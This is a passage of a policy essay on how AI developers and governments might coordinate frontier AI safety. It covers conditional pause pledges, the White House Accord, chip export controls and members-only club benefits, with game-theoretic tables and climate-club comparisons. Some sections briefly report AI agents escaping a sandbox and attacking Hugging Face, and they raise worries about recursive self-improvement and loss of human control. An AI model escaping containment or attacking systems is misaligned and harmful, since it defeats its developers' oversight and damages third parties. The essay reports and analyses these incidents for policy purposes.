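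The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test concerns the actual pace, so a model would not meet it if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

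The new policy still allows the small-addition argument but adds some procedure. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by what other developers are doing, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve. These requirements make a decision to follow careless rivals more visible than a footnote did, but not much harder to make.

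Anthropic's reason for the rewrite deserves some weight. If careful companies paused while others continued, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits this had not yet happened, so it gave up a firm promise in anticipation of a situation it considered likely. According to Quartz, it also blamed a regulatory climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

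In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) edited the policy to clarify that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, even when the policy did not require it. That reassures anyone who trusts Anthropic's judgement, but rivals cannot rely on it because the edit does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

### The argument against pausing alone

In June 2026 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a general slowdown. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together. Speaking to CNN, Clark compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The post described how AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with Claude, its main model, writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase.

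Anthropic accepted that one company could pause more easily than a group could agree to pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarised its argument that a lone pause would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Anthropic wrote that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

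Anthropic probably overstated how little a lone pause would achieve. In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory still reduced risk about a quarter as much as a common rule did. But the model assumes that all laboratories are equally careful. If the most careful company pauses, less careful rivals also gain influence, which was Anthropic's main worry. This argument is strongest against a long pause, since a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to decide who leads the industry.

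The argument also suited Anthropic commercially. Quartz reported that the company had just raised $65 billion and had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in the same week. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the argument was "a genuine call to slow down". That may be unfair, but a company that offers to stop only if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others accept.

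OpenAI took a different line that week, arguing in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". On this view, regulation would solve free-riding by binding every company at once, which would make conditional promises between them unnecessary. This position leaves open what a company should do before the regulation exists.

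### Companies that slowed down anyway

Within six months, both companies had slowed some of their work without an agreement. OpenAI had already halted part of its training after the Hugging Face incident. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

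Late that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

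In October, Amodei defended Anthropic against critics by pointing out that it had held back a model called Mythos for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November he disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

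A company that pauses releases loses revenue, but it can keep training models and use them internally to speed up its research. Its rivals may fall further behind without noticing. A pause in training slows frontier development, so OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's training delay are better evidence of willingness to fall behind rivals than a pause in releases would be.

These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes restraint by one company impossible, but they are poor evidence that restraint spreads. Anthropic's November announcement came two months after OpenAI's pause. It may have been a response, or each company may have been alarmed by what it saw in its own models. Since neither had promised in advance to pause, a rival could not have relied on a pause when making its own plans. And a company that expects its rivals to slow down regardless of what it does can benefit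 from the extra safety while catching up.

### What Amodei promised alone and what he left to others

In September, Amodei (2026) set out a more deliberate programme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that in six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He thought the extra time would have achieved less in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

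Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first is a commitment Anthropic made on its own. The company committed immediately to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The second step is for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

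Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's unconditional promise leading another to make the same one, and it took only days. But the measure requires fairly little of a company and leaves it free to develop models at any speed, so the quick reply is weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a more demanding offer.

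Amodei ranked several possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He thought each side would lose little strategic advantage even under the speed limit if progress slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if both sides slow down together, but a country that slowed down alone could lose a great deal.

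In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for US legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and let the evaluators in. They would also face speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, and a broader duty to pace frontier development. Anthropic had already begun working with evaluators and had taken what Amodei called "first steps" towards following the other principles voluntarily, which it hoped to formalise later.

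Anthropic is taking those steps but has not yet formally committed to them. An October roadmap calls for it to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework could turn the steps into promises, but because it concerns public policy, it may not bind Anthropic until a legislature acts.

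Amodei did make one promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and wrote that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The promise is broad, but its only test is what Anthropic believes, so nobody outside the company could show that Anthropic had broken it.

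### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The one-page text calls for four layers of control. Each developer should have internal systems that track dangerous capabilities and can stop its models from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run these systems, an outside auditor should check that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both the team and the response to any problems the auditor finds.

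Signing together helps because a company that pays for audits knows that its main American rivals have promised to do the same. But the promises don't depend on each other. If Meta dropped its auditor, Google's promise to hire one would still stand, and Google would have no agreed way to respond. Deutscher also notes that the signatories already followed several of the practices, so in part they promised to continue what they were doing.

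The accord provides no sanctions. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and company representatives are to meet regularly to work out standards. Basu reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could reduce the pressure for a law that would bind companies that did not sign.

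### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed what people can do. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a common measure.

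The proposal addresses free-riding directly. A cautious company would not be left behind, because its rivals would stop at the same limit until they also had adequate safeguards. The proposal also combines an if-then commitment with a conditional pledge, because a model's capabilities trigger a duty that is meant to apply to everyone. Alaga and Schuett had proposed much the same idea, called coordinated pausing, three years earlier.

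Altman and Brockman have not yet offered anything that a rival could accept. They said that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Another developer cannot work out what it would be giving up until the limit has a number, and it cannot know whether OpenAI has stopped unless someone checks.

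They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. This promise doesn't require any rival to act first. It has the same weakness as Amodei's promise to stop, because OpenAI itself would judge whether people were losing control.

### Whether companies should set their own pace

David Karpf, a critic of technology companies, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is the wrong person to draw up these plans. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but says that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals at the time, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

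Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that government backing to become dependent on the companies they watch, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did with Enron. He also cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency she used to lead, could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

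The companies respond that they want governments to take over. Amodei asked for legislation in both essays, and Altman has welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. In its policy, Anthropic describes third-party oversight of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations. In this view, voluntary steps are a stopgap until a law passes, and they show lawmakers what is practical.

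Karpf would reply that the companies are still trying to choose the law. He thinks Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, such as a requirement that everyone adopt tests and audits it already carries out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is friendlier to pacing but has a related complaint. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

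Karpf is persuasive about enforcement. In May 2025 Anthropic was promising to pause training under stated conditions. By February 2026 it had declined to make that promise alone, a change that needed only its own board's approval. A law would have been harder to drop. But his suspicion of motives proves less than he implies, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make everyone safer. Criticising the companies' voluntary steps also does not produce a law. The US government had just responded to the summer's safety failures with the accord, so for the time being the companies would set the pace, whether or not they should.

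### Which promises would change a rival's choice

The five-player example helps distinguish promises that influence a rival from those that only reassure the public. Suppose player B is deciding whether to refuse while the other four contribute. Some of the four have promised to stop if B refuses, and the rest will contribute regardless. B gets 1.0 by contributing. The last column gives how likely B must think it is that those players will stop for contributing to be worthwhile, assuming either all of them stop or none do.

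| Players who would stop | B gets by refusing if they do | Chance needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | Cannot be deterred |
| 1 | 1.2 | Cannot be deterred |
| 2 | 0.8 | Above 75% |
| 3 | 0.4 | Above 50% |
| 4 | 0 | Above 37.5% |

One company's conditional pledge reduces the temptation to free-ride but does not remove it. Two pledges can be enough if B is fairly sure that both companies mean them. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could be one, and the clauses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 could be others. But OpenAI wrote only that it could lower its safeguards, and Google DeepMind only that its adoption of safeguards might depend on other companies. A rival would have to guess whether either company would act, and this wording is unlikely to convince it that the odds are three to one that they would.

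OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in the autumn of 2026 without knowing that anyone else would. A rival could reasonably conclude that they would stay careful even if it did not, just as other governments could expect the European Union to cut its emissions anyway. That is no reason to regret the pauses, which reduced risk directly. But for companies that care about safety, an offer to do more than they otherwise would is a better tool than a threat to stop being careful, because rivals are more likely to believe it.

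Amodei relies on another kind of influence, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In the five-player example, a lone contributor loses 0.6, so a reputational benefit greater than 0.6 would make contributing worthwhile even if nobody else did. Better recruitment may well make up for the burden of publishing a risk report, but it is unlikely to make up for the losses from a long pause in training. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else.

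A more useful promise would name the rivals whose conduct it depends on, so that an obscure developer elsewhere could not release the company from it. It would refer to something outsiders can observe, such as the start of a training run above a stated size, and say what the company will do beyond its existing plans and until when. For example, Anthropic could offer to delay its next such run by three months if OpenAI and Google DeepMind delayed theirs. Each company would know what it was giving up and getting in return, and if either rival declined, Anthropic would have lost nothing by asking.

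## Chips, models and information reserved for members

An offer to delay a training run appeals only to rivals that want a delay. A developer or government that thinks the danger is exaggerated needs another reason to accept safety rules, and a club good can provide one. Members do their share of the safety work, which protects everyone, and in return they get something valuable that outsiders can't have.

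### How large the benefit must be

A player in the five-player example loses 0.6 on balance by contributing, so a members-only benefit worth more than 0.6 makes contributing worthwhile no matter how many others contribute. If the benefit is 0.7, each of the five members gets 1.7, while a player who left would get 1.6.

In practice, the value of a benefit usually changes with the size of the club. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Club Approach* that better access to members' markets becomes more valuable as a club grows, whereas exclusive technology probably becomes less valuable, because each new member is another competitor that has it. The table shows how this affects the five players. With market access, a member gets 0.25 for every other member. With exclusive technology, a lone member gets 0.9, and each additional member reduces the benefit per member by 0.2.

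| Members, including the newcomer | Newcomer's benefit from market access | Newcomer's benefit from exclusive technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A player joins if its benefit would exceed 0.6. If the club offers market access, nobody wants to join first, so three players have to start it together, after which the fourth and fifth join readily. Most of what an AI club could offer is technology. If that technology is exclusive to members, two players join at once and the third stays out.

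Members can also pay outsiders to join. When three players cooperate without a club good, each gets 0.2 and the two outsiders get 1.2 each. If the three together paid each outsider 0.6 to join, all five would contribute. The three would then end with 0.6 each and the two former outsiders with 1.6 each. Everyone would do better than before, but each player would rather receive the payment than make it.

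### Simulated climate clubs

Hovi and colleagues simulated the growth of climate clubs with data on 168 countries, counting the European Union as one country. Each member had to spend 1 per cent of its GDP on cutting emissions, and if every country joined, the club would prevent damage worth three times what it spent. A few enthusiastic founders joined without an inducement, while every other country joined only if it gained by doing so.

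Members traded with each other on better terms. In some runs they also promised to cut their emissions further if a particular country joined. The table gives the share of world emissions the club ended up covering.

| Trade benefit | US and EU as founders | US and EU, with conditional promises | China as founder | China, with conditional promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
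| Small | 50% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 61% | 79% | 0% | 76% |
| Large | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The small benefit is the realistic one. It adds about 0.3 per cent to the GDP of each member of a US–EU club, in line with estimates for a trade deal the two were then negotiating. The medium benefit is twice as large. The large one covers the whole cost of membership once the other members make up 55 per cent of the world economy.

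In the simulation, conditional promises without a trade benefit worked for only two sets of founders, and a small trade benefit without promises attracted only China. With both promises and a medium trade benefit, every club grew to cover 76 to 80 per cent of emissions. Trade benefits bring in the first large countries, and their entry makes both the market and the promises more valuable to the next countries considering whether to join.

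The simulation also contradicts the treaty theory's prediction that coalitions shrink as the stakes rise. When Hovi and colleagues raised the assumed damage from climate change by half, participation rose in most scenarios and fell in none. One reason may be that their founders, unlike Barrett's countries, stay as long as the club leaves them better off than they would be with no club, even if they could gain by leaving on their own.

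Paying others to join worked even better in a version of the same model used by Sælen (2016) in *Side-payments*. The United States alone could form a club covering 67 per cent of emissions for $65 billion a year, and together with the European Union it could reach 87 per cent for $128 billion. Payments go only to newcomers, while a club good also goes to members that would have stayed without it. But if cutting emissions is worth only twice its cost instead of three times, neither the United States alone nor the two together could sustain a club through founders' payments alone.

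Payments work in this model because countries are unequal. Some emit a lot but have small economies, so a modest payment buys a large cut. Sælen found that if all countries were identical, the benefits of cutting emissions would have to be 34 times the cost for any of the clubs to succeed, compared with 1.8 times using real data. Inequality helps less in AI because the companies and governments whose restraint matters most are also among the richest, and Sælen found rich countries hard to recruit with money.

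A superpower's refusal to join need not ruin a climate club. *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) compared simulations in which the United States would join a club that served its interests with others in which it refused on any terms. Refusal lowered the club's coverage of world emissions by an average of only 5 percentage points without conditional promises, and by 12 points with them. Clubs without the United States rarely covered more than half of world emissions, though, and an AI club without it would have far less to offer, since American companies design most of the best chips and train most of the best models.

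The model makes the favourable assumptions that countries keep every promise, believe each other's promises and face no domestic opposition. When Hovi and colleagues added a political penalty for cooperating with a military adversary, deals between the largest emitters fared worse, mainly because of China's disputes with the United States and India.

Actual climate clubs have achieved much less. Unger (2026) writes in *Climate club politics* that groups such as the Climate Club, which the G7 countries launched in 2022, rarely adopt numerical goals and tend to take on so many members that they face the same difficulties as the UN talks. Their strengths are technical exchange and raising awareness. Their record is weak evidence about the theory because, as Hovi and colleagues note, existing clubs offer neither exclusive benefits nor conditional promises. It may still be evidence about the politics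 of clubs, if governments like them mainly because membership requires so little.

### Chips for Peace

A benefit could hold an AI club together if it were worth more to members than the freedom to ignore the rules, and if the club could keep it from outsiders without great expense. The benefit should also not add to the danger that the club exists to reduce. Advanced chips easily meet the first condition, because a developer without them cannot compete at the frontier. Belfield notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and that another jump of that size by 2030 would take tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

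The best-known proposal for using them this way is O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology alongside controls on its spread. Member states would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, to common standards aimed at preventing global catastrophe.
- Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits with other members, for instance through subsidised use of models, computing capacity or cash.
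- They would keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, partly by denying them chips and cloud computing.

Sharing benefits compensates states for the burden of regulating, and a state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing its chips. O'Keefe thought the United States and its allies could carry out this threat because they contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. At the time, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could make the lithography machines needed to produce them.

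Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement has a stricter entry test. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. Belfield would apply the same idea within countries, letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. The domestic rule needs no treaty, but a government strong enough to deny its leading companies chips could also order them to be careful.

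Chips are the main input to the AI race, so a club that rewards its members with computing power helps them build more capable models sooner. In Gan's simulations, requiring more safety work without limiting speed made laboratories race harder, and a generous supply of chips could have a similar effect. Chips are a sensible reward only if the club also limits what members may do with them.

O'Keefe raises a second danger, that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with both. He concludes that the benefits must be useful to the recipient while it is a member but not after it defects, which is hard to arrange for hardware it physically holds. Renting out computing power would be safer, because the owner can cut off access.

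O'Keefe also concedes that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own frontier models, or sees a company as a national champion, has less reason to enforce the rules.

### US export controls in late 2026

The United States already decides which countries get advanced chips, but it bases those decisions on alliances and security risk rather than on how well countries regulate AI. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to creating formal tiers of membership. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, kept the existing ban on arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and put most of the world in a middle group. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies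 had to comply.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes to chip sales. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. They also need one to sell such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials see a risk of diversion there. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

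The first change closes a large gap. Chinese developers could not freely import the best American chips, but they could rent them in a third country. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* appeared alongside the outlet's report that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang had enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips at overseas* (2026) identifies Alice Huang as a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule came out. Although the sales figure does not show how much of this trade was illegal, it does show that controls on shipping alone were a poor way to keep outsiders from the benefit.

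Exclusion also costs members money, since they lose revenue on every chip they refuse to sell. Sellers and their customers therefore share an interest in getting around the rule, which is much less true when a benefit costs nothing to withhold.

Exclusion will matter less as China makes more of its own chips. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that an independent Chinese chip industry would leave his plan "seriously weakened" unless the plan admitted China. Export controls encourage China to build that industry by giving Chinese manufacturers customers who cannot buy American chips. China's government also wants independence for its own sake, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the US government still allowed them to buy.

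But Chinese chips had not replaced American ones by late 2026. The Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a company would make large concessions to keep its access. Chips are therefore valuable for bargaining now but will probably become less so, and a government that wants to trade them for safety has a reason to do it soon.

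### Whether a security measure can reward safety

Export controls can slow China down without giving it any reason to be careful, because a benefit affects a country's behavior only if behaving better would earn it. In the five-player example, suppose members get a benefit of 0.7 but one player can never become a member. That player still loses 0.6 by contributing, so it doesn't contribute.

The US controls do not offer China easier access in exchange for adopting safety rules. The Commerce Department bureau responsible for them announced the November rule as a way to protect national security and stop companies from getting round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). It did not mention easier access for countries or companies that adopt safety rules. The controls may still reduce danger by leaving fewer companies near the frontier, but they would do so by weakening a competitor rather than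 changing its incentives.

The US government has nevertheless shown that it will negotiate access to chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The condition could instead have been outside testing of the models that Chinese companies trained on those chips.

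Such a trade has risks. China could use the chips for military work, and it could stop the testing once it had them. Giving a rival more computing power also narrows the American lead, and a lead can make it easier for developers to be cautious. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay its work under some conditions when no rival is close. But Fudenberg and Koh found that a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, so keeping China behind indefinitely might push Chinese developers to race even if it gives American developers room to slow down.

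Rented computing power could avoid part of this problem, and the November rule happens to create a way to offer it. The United States could license a data centre in, say, Malaysia to serve a Chinese developer that accepts agreed tests, and withdraw the licence if the developer stops cooperating. The chips would stay outside China, and a developer that cheated could keep at most what it had already trained. China's government might refuse, since it wants to escape dependence on computing power that Washington can switch off. American politics may be just as large an obstacle, as Congress was weighing stricter controls in early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

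Conditional access would be easier to arrange with countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. The United States already attaches conditions to some deals. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to work with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on data centres, with safeguards to secure them and keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. A similar agreement could require safety tests for any frontier model trained there. Few leading developers are based in such countries now, so the immediate gain would be small. But the requirement would make it harder for a developer to escape strict rules at home by moving its training abroad.

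### Early access to powerful models

A company can withdraw access to a model much more easily than it can recover a chip. As long as the weights stay on the developer's computers, members use the model over the internet and the developer can cut them off at any time. Serving a few more customers also costs little, so restricted access is close to an ideal club good in terms of exclusion and expense.

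Early access to models is most valuable for defence against hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic let a group of technology companies and other organisations use Mythos before its wider release, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. A few months' head start could let defenders do this before attackers had similar tools. For a government without a frontier developer of its own, a guaranteed place in such programmes might justify adopting common safety rules.

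Early access to models would do less to influence the developers that create the danger, because they already have powerful models. The benefit also expires once a similar model is on general sale. A club would therefore need a steady supply of new models that members could use first, which would give it an interest in continued rapid progress.

Outsiders also get part of the benefit, because when a member repairs a flaw in widely used software, anyone who installs the update gains the same protection. That weakens the reason to join, but nobody should want to stop it, since the programme is meant to make software safer. Careless members are a more serious concern, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Each new member adds staff who could misuse the access or lose control of it, so the club has to stay selective even when it wants to grow.

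### Warnings and safety methods

Withholding safety information from outsiders can harm a club's own members. Hovi and colleagues recount a similar point that Barrett made about research in environmental treaties. Several agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, require members to cooperate on research but do not encourage them to keep the results from outsiders, probably because members would suffer from the extra pollution outsiders would produce. Likewise, if a club kept a better way of controlling AI agents to itself, outsiders' agents would be more dangerous to its members than if it had shared the method.

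Urgent warnings also need to quickly reach anyone who might be harmed by an incident, many of whom will never train a frontier model. A warning service limited to frontier developers would not have reached Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's accident.

Technical details are a better candidate for a members-only benefit. A report that explains exactly how an AI agent escaped from its test environment would help other developers fix their own test environments, but it could also help attackers. The developer may not want to publish it for that reason, or because it reveals too much about the developer's systems. It might withhold the report if the only alternative were publishing it, but share it with a small group that had promised confidentiality and agreed to send similar reports in return.

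The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, works roughly like a club that reserves safety information for its members. It requires members to show a commitment to safety, and in March 2025 it announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such information is useful, but a leading developer finds many of the same problems through its own testing, so access is probably not enough to persuade it to slow down. Access could persuade it to accept a less demanding condition, such as promptly reporting its own accidents.

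### Insurance, liability and government contracts

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can make companies more careful if they monitor their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. These measures can more than offset moral hazard, insured companies' tendency to take less care because they have less to lose from an accident. Insurers have the most room to improve care when an accident could be catastrophic and would harm people other than the company's customers. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so without insurance it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

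Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. It would cover the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. Because the members would share the cost of one another's disasters, including some of the harm to outsiders, each would have a financial reason to insist that the others take precautions.

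Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover. The law would also have to stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns. If a developer could not operate without cover, the mutual's refusal to insure it would work much like the loss of a licence. Premiums would be hard to set because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk.

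A government could instead offer to limit careful companies' liability for accidents, as US law does for nuclear power. Developers might value this protection highly, and outsiders could not get it. But it would leave victims or taxpayers to pay for the largest disasters and weaken the incentive to prevent them. Modest protection for companies that pass demanding inspections might be worth the risk, but generous protection would undo much of what the inspections achieved.

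Government contracts are easy to reserve for members, but they are small compared with the sums at stake in the race. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following year, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors. Contracts may influence a smaller developer, or bring prestige that helps win private customers, but they are unlikely to persuade a market leader to slow down.

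Governments also buy AI for reasons other than safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. So a government buyer can punish a company for restraint as well as reward it. Safety conditions would be more dependable if legislation set them for all departments than if each department set its own.

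### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, offers a modest benefit to companies that sign. The EU's AI Act requires every company that provides such models in the EU to document them, and requires those with the most capable models to also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The code sets out ways to meet these duties. Companies that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means.

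The EU gives up little by offering this benefit, which doesn't make models more powerful. It attracted most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta evidently valued the freedom to choose its own methods more than the lighter burden.

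The Commission can reward signatories without adding risk by sparing them duplicate paperwork. But if it checked them less thoroughly, a careless company could sign to avoid attention.

The legal duties apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, and a company can avoid them only by giving up the European market. Lighter paperwork therefore only has to outweigh whatever a company would gain by complying in its own way. It could never persuade a developer to take expensive precautions that it was otherwise free to skip.

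## Tariffs and market access as penalties on outsiders

Access to a large market can put pressure on governments as well as companies. The economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for his work on climate change, wants countries that cut their emissions to charge a tariff on everything they buy from countries that don't.

Penalties have a large advantage over rewards because a club has to reward every member, but it never has to impose a penalty if the threat of it persuades everyone to join.

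### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, such as $25. All members put the same percentage tariff on every import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on the emissions from making the goods, because its purpose is to get the exporter's government to join. Those emissions are also only part of the harm, since a country outside the club harms others through all its emissions.

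Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, each of which cares only about its own income. A computer searched for stable clubs, meaning those in which no group of regions of any size could gain by changing sides together. The table shows the choice facing the United States, with its gains in billions of dollars a year, when the other high-income countries are members and the target price is $25.

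| | US joins | US stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out of the club. The tariff raises the net benefit of joining by about $52 billion a year. Roughly $16 billion of that comes from avoiding harm to its exports, and $37 billion comes from charging tariffs on the countries still outside. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. That gain disappears once every country has joined, but a country that then quit would face tariffs from all the others.

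### Where the club fails

Nordhaus ran the model with 44 combinations of four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. No region joined the club at any carbon price when the tariff was zero.

| Target price per tonne | Emission cut if all join | Regions that joined, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All, at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 at a 1% tariff; all at about 2% or more |
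| $50 | 36% | About 3 at a 2% tariff; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 at a 9% tariff; never all, even at 10% |

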